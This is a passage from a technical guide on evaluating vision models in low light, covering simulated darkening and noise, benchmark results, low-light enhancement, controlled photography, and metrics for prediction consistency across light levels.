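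The order of darkening and adding noise matters, because darkening a noisy image shrinks signal and noise together and leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose white fills a pixel with 10,000 electrons in good light and read noise is 5 electrons. Six stops down, the pixel collects 156 electrons and has a signal-to-noise ratio of 11.6. Nine stops down, it collects 20 electrons and has a ratio of 2.9. If the software adds noise at six stops and then darkens the image by another three, the image has the brightness of nine stops but keeps the ratio of 11.6.

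Park and colleagues call their noise level-dependent, but their formulas draw its strength from the same range at all five levels. That range, a factor of 100 to 300, corresponds to a loss of 6.6 to 8.2 stops. L1 is therefore only two stops darker than the original but has the grain of a scene about seven stops darker, while L5, at nine stops, has less grain than its darkness would produce. They separate noise from brightness on purpose, with some justification, because a camera that raises its gain does produce bright, grainy pictures, and L1 could pass for a photograph of a nearly dark room. But with a real camera, losing light always worsens the signal-to-noise ratio, and the five levels do not reproduce that. To reproduce it, a tester can darken the raw reading, add the noise, and then apply the gain that the camera would have chosen.

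DarkEQA also has a noise-free version of every dark picture, so a tester can measure how much harm darkness does alone and how much the noise adds. However, the noise-free pictures go only through the three formulas, while the noisy ones also go through the imitation camera, which discards two of the three colour readings at each point and estimates them again. Some of the apparent effect of noise may come from this re-estimation. Running the imitation camera with all four kinds of noise switched off would show how much.

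### How much darkness and noise cost in DarkEQA

Park and colleagues rendered 3,911 pictures from 52 indoor scenes in HM3D-Sem, a collection of 3D scans. The benchmark has about 9,400 questions on these pictures. They ask what kind of room the picture shows, whether the room suits an activity such as sleeping, whether a certain object is present, what colour something is, and which object is closest. Fixed rules derive the correct answers from the labels in the 3D data, so no person or AI model has to write them. Each model being tested picks one answer from a short list.

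The table gives accuracy in percent. Where there are two figures, the first is for darkness alone and the second for darkness with noise. Park and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, only with noise.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.6 | 65.2 / 57.4 | 63.3 / 56.9 | 59.5 / 52.6 | 55.2 / 46.9 | 47.1 / 39.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 75.7 | 75.9 / 70.3 | 75.3 / 69.0 | 73.1 / 65.0 | 67.7 / 56.6 | 52.2 / 41.3 |
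| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.1 | 73.9 / 68.5 | 74.0 / 67.1 | 71.8 / 61.7 | 66.8 / 55.3 | 55.6 / 42.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.9 | 74.0 / 68.5 | 73.1 / 66.4 | 69.3 / 59.5 | 62.9 / 50.5 | 45.9 / 31.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.8 | 72.3 / 66.4 | 71.9 / 65.3 | 68.5 / 57.4 | 58.3 / 46.1 | 36.8 / 31.8 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 74.8 | 75.0 / 69.0 | 74.3 / 68.0 | 72.0 / 63.3 | 65.5 / 55.4 | 49.2 / 37.7 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 70.8 | 70.5 | 66.9 | 64.4 | 59.3 |

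Darkness alone does little harm at first. The six open models average 73.0 percent on the originals, 72.0 percent at four stops and 47.8 percent at nine. Noise lowers their average by 6.0 points at L1, where darkness alone lowers it by only 0.3. At L5, noise lowers it by 10.4 points, on top of the 25.2 lost to darkness. A test that darkened pictures by two stops without adding noise would therefore have revealed almost nothing wrong with most of these models.

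GPT-4o is the most robust to darkness. The larger Qwen model scores lower than the smaller one at L5 (31.5 percent against 42.8 percent with noise), so larger models don't always perform better in the dark.

Park and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the questions without any picture, to measure how well it could guess from general knowledge. At L5, some of the models that received the noisy picture scored lower than GPT-4 did without one. Accuracy fell below this baseline at L4 and L5 on questions about colour, and at L5 on questions about room type. An extremely dark picture can therefore be worse than no picture, presumably because the models still base their answers on it.

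These figures measure accuracy, so they do not show how often a model changed its answer between levels. They also come from rendered rooms, and the 2025 version of the work by Park and colleagues leaves any gap between simulated and real pictures to later research. A model's 56 percent at L4 should therefore not be taken to predict its accuracy in a real room 7.5 stops darker.

### Brightening the picture before the model gets it

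Low-light enhancement software brightens dark pictures, and usually also reduces noise and restores colour. Park and colleagues used a recent program of this kind, DarkIR, to process the images before giving them to the six open models. The table gives the six models' average accuracy in percent, calculated from their individual results.

| Pictures | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
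| Darkness alone | 72.7 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 62.7 | 47.8 |
| Darkness alone, then DarkIR | 70.9 | 71.7 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 68.9 |
| Darkness and noise | 66.7 | 65.4 | 59.9 | 51.8 | 37.4 |
| Darkness and noise, then DarkIR | 62.0 | 57.4 | 53.9 | 58.7 | 61.5 |

On noisy pictures, DarkIR lowers accuracy at L1 to L3 and raises it at L4 and L5, by 24 points at L5, the darkest level. The enhanced pictures from L5 score higher than those from L2, even though an L5 picture in DarkEQA is in effect an L2 picture with another five stops of light removed, and so cannot contain more information. The failure at L2 must therefore come largely from how DarkIR handles moderately dark, noisy pictures. Park and colleagues likewise suspect that enhancement programs are biased towards certain levels of darkness. The large gain at L5 may not carry over to real cameras, because a real picture at nine stops would have more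 noise than the simulated one.

Without noise, DarkIR restores most of the lost accuracy even at L5. Either sixteen tones are enough to answer questions about rooms and furniture, or the noise-free images kept more than sixteen. The second is possible because Park and colleagues describe no step for rounding these images to 8 bits.

Wu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Light Enhancement Effect on Classification and Detection*, compared 12 enhancement methods on four classifiers and three object detectors. They concluded that enhancement does not notably help recognition and can harm it, but in their figures the effect depends on whether the classifier had trained on dark pictures.

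In one experiment, the classifiers had trained only on well-lit pictures from Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. The dark test pictures came from a formula applied to the finished values, scaled from 0 to 1:

new value = β × (α × old value)^γ

Here α and β are random factors slightly or moderately below 1, and γ lies between 1.5 and 4.5. With α and β at 1, a γ of 3 darkens mid-grey from 0.5 to 0.125 but leaves white at 1. Less light would darken both by the same factor, so these images have stronger contrast than a dim scene. The formula also adds no noise. The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the methods, UTV and Zero.

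| Classifier | Well-lit pictures | Dark pictures | Dark, then UTV | Dark, then Zero | Dark, after training on dark pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 84.8 | 74.2 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| ResNet | 86.1 | 74.8 | 78.8 | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| DenseNet | 84.2 | 75.1 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 79.9 |
| ViT | 91.6 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 88.8 | 90.4 |

UTV recovers more than half of VGG's loss but slightly harms ViT. Zero lowers ResNet by 7 points and raises ViT by nearly 4. A tester therefore cannot assume that an enhancement program will affect two classifiers the same way. Every classifier scores higher in the last column, which uses no enhancement, than with either program. Once the classifiers had trained on dark pictures, enhancing the training and test pictures hardly helped. The best of the 12 methods raised ResNet from 82.2 to 82.7 percent and slightly lowered VGG and ViT.

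Wu and colleagues also used real photographs, which matter more here because the formula is weak. They collected 3,853 dark pictures in 19 categories and trained the classifiers on part of them. The best enhancement method for each classifier raised ResNet's accuracy from 78.6 to 81.7 percent and ViT's from 80.6 to 83.0, but raised VGG's and DenseNet's by only about half a point. With 787 test pictures, that is about four pictures, too few to justify choosing a method. For object detection, they used 7,363 real photographs from the ExDark collection. YOLOv7, the best of the three detectors, scored 76.1 on the usual scale of 0 to 100 without enhancement, and all 12 methods lowered its score, to between 70.2 and 75.9.

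Enhancement seems most useful for a model that nobody can retrain, in light far darker than its training pictures. If the model can be retrained, this evidence favors trying dark training pictures first. If the finished system includes an enhancement program, the test has to run the program and the model together, including at the mild levels where DarkIR did harm. A program that switches on only in deep darkness avoids that harm, but the light level at which it switches on also needs testing, because the picture changes abruptly there.

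### What a darkened daylight picture leaves out

A computed dark image starts from a photograph taken in good light, with camera settings to match. If the scene itself loses four stops of light, auto-exposure may quadruple both the shutter time and the gain, which makes the picture bright, blurred and grainy. The formulas instead produce a dark, sharp and clean picture. A classifier can therefore pass on computed images and fail on photographs taken in poor light, or the other way round.

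Software can imitate motion blur if the tester knows the shutter time and how fast things move. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 10 centimetres during a 1/15-second exposure. At the 43.8 pixels per metre of the security camera described earlier, that produces a blur about four pixels long. The software has to blur each object according to its own movement, because blurring the whole picture by the same amount imitates a moving camera rather than a person walking past a parked car.

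Lamps are harder, because the formulas darken the whole picture by the same number of stops. A real red traffic light stays as bright at night while everything around it darkens, which usually makes it easier to find but may make it glare. In a darkened daylight picture, it dims with everything else. Headlights that were off at noon remain off, so the picture lacks their glare and the bright patch they throw on the road. If a lit lamp had already reached 255, the file doesn't record how bright it was. Darkening the picture by six stops turns the lamp a flat grey of 39, although the real lamp might still be white.

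Uniform darkening also keeps the shadows of the original photograph. A street photographed at noon and darkened by software still has the short shadows of the midday sun, while a real street at night has pools of light under the lamps and deep shadow between them. Imitating this requires the shape of the scene and the position of every lamp, which a single photograph does not supply.

With a 3D model of the scene, the tester can switch off the sun, switch on the lamps and render the picture again. *EgoNight* (2026) combines videos rendered in Blender with real recordings, matching day and night versions of the same scenes and actions. Its 3,658 questions cover 90 videos, and the multimodal models tested on them did substantially worse at night. Rendering puts the shadows and the glow of the lamps in the right places, but the tester still has to simulate the noise, blur and auto-exposure of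 the camera that the system will use.

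## Photographing test scenes under controlled light

A photograph taken in dim light already contains the camera's noise, blur and automatic adjustments, so the tester doesn't have to simulate them. The tester keeps the scene still, dims the lamps and takes a photograph at each light level, ideally with the camera that the finished system will use. This takes much longer than darkening existing image files. Many such tests also use printed pictures in place of objects, and a classifier may fail on a photograph of a poor print even in good light.

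### Taking the photographs

1. Fix the camera and the scene in place, in a room that lets in no other light. A small shift in viewpoint can also change a label.
2. Measure the lux at the object, with the meter facing the same way as the surface the camera sees. The number on a lamp's dial doesn't tell you how much light arrives there.
3. Photograph the well-lit reference several times.
4. Dim the lamps to the next light level, wait for the lamps and the camera to settle, measure the lux again and take the same number of photographs. Continue down to the darkest level in the operating conditions.
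5. Return to the bright level and photograph the scene once more. If the framing has changed since the first reference, something moved during the session.
6. With every photograph, record the lux, shutter time, aperture, gain, white balance, focus and file format, and the version of the camera's software.

One lamp rarely covers the whole range of light levels. Dimming a studio lamp from 100 to 1 percent reduces its light by 6.6 stops, but a moonlit road at 0.2 lux is 12.3 stops darker than a reference scene at 1,000 lux. Grey filters over the lamp can make up the difference. They also avoid the colour change that some lamps show when dimmed, which a tester could mistake for an effect of darkness.

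The tester also has to choose between fixed exposure and auto-exposure. Fixed settings show how underexposure affects the classifier. With auto-exposure, the result also depends on how the camera compensates, as it will in use. A product that relies on auto-exposure needs to be tested with it, and a test at fixed settings helps to explain the product's failures.

Repeated shots matter because auto-exposure settings may differ each time, even in the same light. They also show how often the model's label changes when the light stays the same. If the label changes for 3 scenes in 100 between two bright photographs, then 3 changes in 100 at the next dimmer level are no evidence that dimmer light made the model less consistent.

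### What the camera standard measures

ISO 19093, a camera-testing standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018), follows a similar procedure. The tester photographs a chart of grey steps, colour patches and faint patterns under a dimmable, daylight-coloured lamp. The reference image should be taken at 1,000 lux or more, and must be taken above 500 lux. The test images start at 100 lux, and the suggested levels halve down to 0.19 lux, about the light of a full moon. The camera stands on a bench, but the tester limits the shutter time to what a person could hold steady, which is 1/28 of a second for the usual 28 mm lens. ISO last reviewed the standard in 2023 and kept it in force.

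The tester then assesses exposure time, brightness, noise, fine detail and loss of colour. Image Engineering, which sells charts and lamps for this test, explains in *Low-Light* that the camera's result is the lowest light level at which all five are acceptable, such as 3 lux in its example. ISO lets the user choose the thresholds, so two cameras rated at 3 lux are comparable only if their testers used the same ones.

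A camera that passes may still be a poor match for a classifier. ISO requires at least four shots at each light level but counts only the sharpest. If 30 percent of shots come out blurred at random, all four will be blurred less than 1 percent of the time, so the test report will nearly always describe a sharp picture, even though a classifier in use also gets the blurred ones. The chart also stands still, so the photographs contain no blur from moving objects.

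None of the five measures shows whether a model recognises anything, either. Noise reduction may leave enough detail for a viewer but remove texture that a particular classifier depends on. A camera could also fail the standard because of faded colours, which hardly matter to a classifier that relies on shape. A tester can use the standard's lighting and light levels, but should keep every shot and photograph the objects that the model has to recognise.

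### Rephotographing ImageNet

Setting up a thousand real objects would take a long time, so researchers have photographed pictures of objects instead. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off. Their collection, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

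ResNet-50 recognised 86.3 percent of the originals, 34.4 percent of the auto-exposed photographs with the lamps on, and 30.0 percent with the lamps off. Switching off the lamps accounted for about 4 points of a total loss of more than 50. A screen gives off its own light, so switching off the lamps hardly darkens the picture on it.

The collection also tests whether robustness to digital alterations carries over to real photographs. When Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on heavily altered pictures, its accuracy rose from 51.7 to 57.4 percent on ImageNet-C but fell from 50.4 to 49.1 percent on ImageNet-ES. A good score on digitally altered images is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on real photographs. Replacing half of the basic training pictures with photographs from the dark room raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6 to 55.8 percent.

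In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) replaced the screen with prints, which reflect light as most real objects do. They printed 1,000 of the pictures, five from each of 200 categories, on A4 sheets of PVC. They lit the prints with two lamps in six set-ups that differed in strength and direction. They left out a seventh set-up, with both lamps off, because its photographs were black.

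In each set-up, the camera took five auto-exposed shots and 27 with manual settings. The manual settings combined three gains (ISO 250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16). The collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, therefore has

1,000 pictures × 6 set-ups × (27 + 5) shots = 192,000 photographs

The brightest and darkest manual settings are about 17 stops apart, so many of these photographs are far too light or too dark. The table gives accuracy in percent on the original files and on the auto-exposed photographs of the prints.

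| Model | Parameters, in millions | Training pictures | Originals | Auto-exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | ImageNet | 86.0 | 17.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained on altered pictures | 26 | Larger version of ImageNet | 87.0 | 36.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | ImageNet | 87.8 | 21.9 |
| SwinV2-B | 88 | ImageNet | 91.9 | 30.8 |
| OpenCLIP-b | 87 | 2 billion web pictures with captions | 94.3 | 38.8 |
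| DINOv2-b | 90 | 142 million selected pictures | 93.6 | 44.5 |
| DINOv2-g | 1,100 | 142 million selected pictures | 94.7 | 62.8 |
| Average of all 12 models | | | 90.7 | 34.2 |

SwinV2-B, OpenCLIP-b and DINOv2-b are about the same size and score within 2.4 points of each other on the originals. On the photographs, the gap between the highest and lowest is 13.7 points, and the two with broader training data are ahead. Their designs and training methods also differ, so the data may not explain the whole gap. The second ResNet-50, with more varied training, gained 18.6 points over the first at the same size.

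Larger models did better, but the size of the improvement varied. ResNet-152, which is more than twice as large as ResNet-50, scored only 4.3 points higher, while DINOv2-g, which is 12 times as large as DINOv2-b, scored 18.3 points higher. Even DINOv2-g lost about a third of its accuracy. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### How much of the loss comes from the light

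The results for the separate lighting set-ups suggest that the fall from 90.7 to 34.2 percent is not mainly due to poor light. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives these results for the vision-language model CLIP, which recognised 87.6 percent of the originals. On auto-exposed photographs of the prints, CLIP scored 39.4 percent in the most favourable set-up and 34.9 percent in the least favourable. Its score therefore fell by 48 points even in the best set-up, while the difference between the best and worst set-ups was only 4.5 points.

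That best set-up might itself have been dim, so this comparison is inconclusive. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) reprinted 20 of the 1,000 pictures and photographed them with a different camera. Most of the pictures were about 2 centimetres wide on the page in one version, and they were 13 centimetres wide in another. The same 12 models averaged 53.9 percent accuracy under auto-exposure with the small prints and 86.3 percent with the large ones, compared with 28.4 percent on the released ImageNet-ES Diverse photographs of those 20 pictures.

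Print size alone therefore made a difference of 32 points. The further gap between 28.4 and 53.9 percent is harder to explain. Yuan and colleagues noticed that the released photographs look dark and blurred, and suggested that the white page around a small picture may have misled the auto-exposure. If a camera measures light across the whole frame and most of the frame is bright paper, it shortens the exposure, which leaves the picture in the middle too dark. They could not check this without the uncropped photographs. A tester can avoid the problem by giving the object a background about as bright as the one in the place of use.

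The high scores with large prints don't show that the models work well in the dark. Yuan and colleagues set their lamp to 100, 70, 50, 20 and 1 percent. If its output matches these settings, the first four levels are within 2.3 stops of each other, so most of the test took place in fairly similar light.

To keep the two kinds of loss apart, a tester who uses prints or a screen needs photographs taken in good light:

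loss from rephotographing = accuracy on the original files − accuracy on the bright photographs

loss from light = accuracy on the bright photographs − accuracy on the dark photographs

If a model scores 90 percent on the original files, 80 on the bright photographs and 65 on the dark ones, poor light accounts for 15 of the 25 points lost. A consistency test has to use the bright photograph as the well-lit reference, because comparing dark photographs with the original files would count every printing fault as an effect of the light.

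### Letting the model choose the exposure

Baek, Han and colleagues built ImageNet-ES Diverse to test a remedy called Lens. The camera photographs the same scene at several settings, the model classifies every photograph, and Lens keeps the one on which the model is most confident. In symbols, with x(p) for the photograph taken at setting p,

chosen setting = the p for which the model's highest score on x(p) is largest

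Lens needs no labels and doesn't change the model. The next table compares its accuracy with that of other ways to set the exposure, as a percentage averaged over the same 12 models. "Best fixed" is one manual setting for all pictures, chosen afterwards using the correct answers. "Best per picture" counts a picture as correct if the model got it right at any manual setting.

| Photographs | Auto-exposure | Best fixed | Lens | Best per picture |
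|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES (screen) | 59.8 | 73.4 | 85.6 | 95.4 |
| ImageNet-ES Diverse (prints) | 34.2 | 58.3 | 59.8 | 77.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues, small prints | 53.9 | 55.2 | 52.3 | 79.2 |
| Yuan and colleagues, large prints | 86.3 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues, real objects | 62.5 | 54.9 | 51.4 | 97.9 |

In both ImageNet-ES collections, Lens beats auto-exposure by more than 25 points. On the prints, though, it beats a well-chosen fixed setting by only 1.5 points, so most of its advantage there may come from how badly auto-exposure did. This fits the tests by Yuan and colleagues, in which Lens no longer helps on average once auto-exposure works well. The evidence from real objects is limited to four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) in three kinds of light. That gives each vision model only 12 cases per method, so one case changes its score by about 8 points.

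The last column overstates what a better method could achieve. A program that guesses at random among 200 names is right 0.5 percent of the time, but with 27 independent guesses per picture, it would guess the right name at least once for 13 percent of the pictures.

The main risk of Lens is that it can choose a bad photograph because the model is confidently wrong about it. If a well-exposed photograph gets 0.70 for "stop sign" and a nearly black one gets 0.85 for "speed limit", Lens keeps the nearly black one. Each additional setting adds another chance that a bad photograph will produce a confident mistake. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this danger for poorly calibrated models. Im and colleagues found that when Lens chose wrongly, the chosen photographs tended to produce internal values in the model unlike those from ordinary pictures.

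Their own method takes a vote among the model's predictions for five photographs, choosing those for which the model's internal values are closest to normal. It reached 67.3 percent on the prints, against about 65 percent for the single photograph with the most confident prediction. Voting with the five most confident predictions instead reached 66.8 percent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using several photographs, and a tester could try that without the more complicated way of choosing them.

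Multiple photographs also take longer. Baek and colleagues give 2.41 seconds for all 27 settings, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. The 2.41 seconds equals the sum of the 27 shutter times, so it appears to leave out the time the camera needs to change settings and save each picture. The 18 fastest settings take 0.16 seconds, but they exclude the long exposures that a dark scene needs. The small classifier ResNet-18 was 25.1 percent accurate on the prints with those 18 settings, compared with 34.6 percent with all 27 and 13.1 percent with auto-exposure. Lens is better suited to a fixed security camera, or a robot that can stop, than to a moving car.

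### A result for one camera, one set of settings and one model

With the prints, lighting and model unchanged, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 17.6 percent under auto-exposure to 43.3 percent with Lens. The result depends as much on the camera and its settings as on the model, so a new camera or an update to its software calls for a new test. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) shows that the settings also leave traces in a vision model's internal values. From those values, a simple classifier could identify the camera settings used for an ImageNet-ES photograph far more often than by chance. A model that responded only to the object would not have these traces, though their presence doesn't prove that they change the labels.

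The best setting also differs between models and may produce a picture that looks poor to a person. For three of the lighting set-ups, Baek and colleagues show photographs chosen by Lens that people may find too dark or too bright to make out. The ResNet-50 trained on altered pictures was 64 to 67 percent accurate with such photographs, compared with 20 to 49 percent with those from auto-exposure or a setting that suits human eyes. The auto-exposed pictures were unusually dark, which probably widened this gap. Still, in the earlier tests with a screen, some of the best settings for a model also gave pictures so light that people had trouble recognising the object.

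Testers should therefore not discard photographs because they look bad, or assume that a clear picture is easy for the model. If a person has to check what the system saw, the camera may need to take a second picture for that person.

### Photographs taken outdoors at night

Collections of real night photographs include headlights, wet roads and shop windows, which a dark room lacks. Two of these collections are useful for different purposes. ExDark, used in the detection experiments described earlier, covers everyday objects such as bicycles, dogs and people in many kinds of dim light. It has labels, so a tester can measure accuracy. But there are no daytime versions of the photographs to compare predictions with, so the tester can't calculate an agreement rate.

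Comparing accuracy on ExDark with accuracy on a daytime collection doesn't isolate the effect of darkness. The night photographs may also show smaller objects, more crowded scenes or different breeds of dog, and any of these could lower the score.

ACDC, a collection of street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow, comes closer to a paired test. Each photograph is paired with one of roughly the same place in normal conditions. The buildings and signs mostly match, but the camera was rarely in exactly the same spot, and the cars and pedestrians differ. A model that reports a bus by day and none at night may therefore be correct both times. ACDC labels every pixel by the kind of thing it shows, so testers must cut out individual objects before using it for a classifier.

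To make such loose pairs more informative, the tester can compare only stationary objects, such as traffic signs, and crop them from both photographs. A tester who collects new photographs can also photograph each place twice by day. If the labels agree for 90 percent of the signs between the two daytime visits and for 75 percent between day and night, night accounts for roughly 15 points of disagreement rather than 25, because 10 percent of the labels changed even without darkness.

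| | Compute dark images | Photograph under controlled light | Collect photographs at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to choose it | Early on, or when the test needs many scenes and light levels | When the camera is known and its noise, blur and exposure may affect the result | Before use outdoors, or when glare, street lamps and weather matter |
| What stays the same | Every object and pixel position | The scene and the viewpoint | At best, the place |
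| What it can measure | Agreement, and accuracy if the originals have labels | Agreement, and accuracy if the scenes have labels | Accuracy if someone labels the photographs; agreement only for matched objects |
| Main weakness | Depends on assumptions about the camera | Covers few scenes, and prints or screens add faults of their own | Mixes the effect of light with other differences |

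## Measuring whether predictions stay the same

After running the model on every picture, the tester has a grid with one row per scene, one column per light level and a predicted label in each cell. Consistency measures summarize this grid in different ways, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

An invented example shows how most of the measures work. A classifier labels the same 1,000 scenes in good light and at one dark level, and gets 900 right in good light and 840 in the dark.

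| In good light | In the dark | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 790 |
| Right | Wrong | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 |
| Wrong | The same wrong label | 30 |
| Wrong | A different wrong label | 20 |

### How far accuracy falls

To measure accuracy, the tester needs to know the right answer for every scene. There are two common ways to express a loss:

absolute drop = accuracy in good light − accuracy in the dark = 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06

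relative drop = absolute drop / accuracy in good light = 0.06 / 0.90 = 0.067

The classifier loses 6 percentage points, or 6.7 percent of its correct answers. Its errors rise from 100 to 160, so one could also truthfully report a 60 percent increase in errors. A test report should therefore give both accuracies so that readers can calculate the drop they want. The relative drop helps when comparing models that start from different accuracies. Falls from 90 to 84 percent and from 30 to 24 percent are both 6 points, but the second model loses a fifth of its correct answers.

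Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C results depended on how they measured errors. Across the 15 kinds of change, ResNet-50 made on average 76.7 percent as many errors as AlexNet on the altered pictures. But when they counted only the errors each network added to those it already made on unaltered pictures, ResNet-50 scored 105 percent, slightly worse than AlexNet. They concluded that networks had become more accurate since AlexNet but barely more robust. ResNet-50 is still the better choice for altered pictures, because it is right more often.

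### How many predictions change

The agreement rate needs no correct labels:

agreement rate = darker images with the same label as their reference / all darker images = (790 + 30) / 1,000 = 0.82

The other 18 percent of predictions changed, three times the drop in accuracy. The drop is smaller because the 50 scenes where the prediction went from wrong to right offset 50 of the 110 where it went from right to wrong, and the 20 where it changed from one wrong label to another don't affect accuracy.

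The drop in accuracy can never exceed the share of changed predictions. Let n be the number of scenes, b the number that go from right to wrong, c the number that go from wrong to right, and d the number that go from one wrong label to another. Then

accuracy drop = (b − c) / n

share changed = (b + c + d) / n

share changed − accuracy drop = (2c + d) / n

The last line cannot be negative, because c and d are counts. In the example it is (100 + 20) / 1,000, or 12 points. The drop equals the share changed only if no wrong label changes.

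A tester without correct labels can use the agreement rate to limit how far accuracy could have fallen. If the agreement rate is 98 percent, accuracy on those scenes has fallen by at most 2 points. Readers cannot, however, work out an agreement rate from published accuracies. If accuracy falls from 90 to 84 percent, the share of changed predictions could be anything from 6 to 26 percent. In a test of 1,000 scenes, it reaches 26 percent if all 100 wrong predictions become right and 160 of the right ones become wrong.

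The agreement rate counts a newly correct label as a change just like a new error. A tester who has correct labels can separate them and report the share of recognised scenes that the model loses:

share lost = right to wrong / right in good light = 110 / 900 = 0.122

In practice, answers often change in both directions. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, shifted pictures slightly and asked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, multiple-choice questions about them. Of 27,944 answers on shifted pictures, 694 went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points, although the model changed about 6 percent of its answers. Darkness removes information, while a slight shift preserves almost all of it, so in poor light new errors should outnumber new correct answers by more than they did here.

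### Steady accuracy, changing answers

The clearest demonstration on real photographs is in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2021). Cidon, Pergament and colleagues displayed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks on a computer screen in a curtained room, photographed them with five phones, and labelled all the photographs with the same small classifier, MobileNetV2. They called a picture unstable if the classifier was right on at least one photograph of it and clearly wrong on another.

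In one test, they saved each raw photograph from two of the phones as a JPEG at three quality settings. Accuracy stayed near 54 percent and was slightly higher with the heaviest compression. Yet 7.6 percent of the photographs were classified correctly at one setting and incorrectly at another. The table shows this test and three others.

| What differed | Accuracy, in percent | Unstable, in percent |
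|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85, 50) | 54.0 / 54.3 / 54.5 | 7.6 |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 53.9 / 53.9 / 55.2 / 54.4 | 9.7 |
| Program that converted the raw file (Photoshop, ImageMagick) | 50.0 / 54.8 | 14.1 |
| Phone (five models) | 59 to 64 | 14 to 17 |

The comparison of Photoshop with ImageMagick has only two versions of each photograph, so the share of photographs that changed in each direction can be calculated. The two shares add up to 14.1 percent and differ by 4.8 percentage points. The classifier was therefore right on only the ImageMagick version for about 9.5 percent of the photographs, and on only the Photoshop version for about 4.7 percent.

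Cidon and colleagues also ran the classifier on identical files on five phones with different processors. Only 0.64 percent of the pictures were unstable, apparently because some phones decoded JPEGs differently, and with PNG files there were no differences. So nearly all the instability in the other tests came from the pictures. Cidon and colleagues kept the lighting fixed and left changes in light to later work, but the result matters for tests in poor light too, because a tester who saves the bright pictures as PNG files and the dark ones as JPEGs will count some effects of the file format as effects of darkness.

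Their definition leaves out changes from one wrong label to another, because they saw no good way to judge which of two wrong labels is worse. In the invented example, instability is (110 + 50) / 1,000, or 16 percent, while 18 percent of the labels changed. They also accepted more than one name for some objects. ImageNet has separate labels for "wine bottle" and "red wine", for example, and both describe a bottle of red wine. An agreement rate based on exact names would count a switch between them as a flip, so the tester should merge overlapping names before the test.

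### Several light levels

If a test uses more than one dark level, the tester has to choose which pairs of labels to compare. Suppose two classifiers label the same dog at six light levels.

| | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Flips | Agreement with L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | dog | dog | dog | cat | dog | cat | 3 | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| Classifier B | dog | dog | dog | cat | cat | cat | 1 | 2 of 5, or 40% |

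A agrees with the reference more often than B, but it also flips more often. B works down to L2 and fails from L3 on, so if other scenes show the same pattern, a designer can have the system use its fallback below L2. A has no such cutoff, and a robot using it at dusk would get alternating answers about the same dog, which may be harder to handle than a single change.

The flip probability counts changes between neighbouring levels:

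flip probability = flips between neighbouring levels / pairs of neighbouring levels

It is 3 / 5 for A and 1 / 5 for B. ImageNet-P uses this measure. To build it, Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, each a slightly altered copy of the one before. AlexNet changed its label at 4.89 percent of the steps in brightness. ResNet-50 did so at 62 percent of that rate, or about 3 percent, which is 0.9 flips per photograph over 30 steps. Hendrycks and Dietterich kept the steps small to make even the later frames resemble ordinary photographs, so these figures don't measure consistency in dark scenes.

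Random noise has no natural order, so for noise they compared every frame with the unaltered photograph instead of with the neighbouring frame. Repeated shots at one light level have no natural order either, so the tester should compare each shot with the reference.

A model that makes fewer errors than another can still flip its predictions more often. On the altered pictures of ImageNet-C, ResNet-18 made 84.7 percent as many errors as AlexNet, while VGG-19 made 88.9 percent as many. On ImageNet-P, ResNet-18 flipped at 72.8 percent of AlexNet's rate and VGG-19 at 66.9 percent. The two collections use different alterations, which may explain part of the reversal.

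Flip probability depends on the size of the steps between light levels. If a classifier changes its label once over a range of ten stops, its flip probability is 20 percent with two-stop steps but 5 percent with half-stop steps. Counting flips per scene avoids this problem when the label changes only once. If the label alternates, the count can still rise with smaller steps, because larger steps skip some of the changes. The plan has to fix the light levels for either measure.

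For a system that has to work over the whole range, a stricter measure is the share of scenes that are right at every level:

share right throughout = scenes right at all levels / all scenes = 790 / 1,000 = 0.79

The share of scenes classified correctly at both levels is lower here than the accuracy at either level. In general, the share of scenes classified correctly at every level cannot exceed the lowest accuracy at any level or fall below 1 minus the sum of the error rates, which here is 1 − 0.10 − 0.16 = 0.74. If a classifier is 95 percent accurate at each of six levels, the share can be anywhere from 70 to 95 percent, depending on whether it misclassifies the same scenes each time. Adding a level can only lower the share or leave it unchanged, so two results are comparable only if they cover the same levels. The measure also counts a scene misclassified only at the darkest level the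 same as one misclassified at every level.

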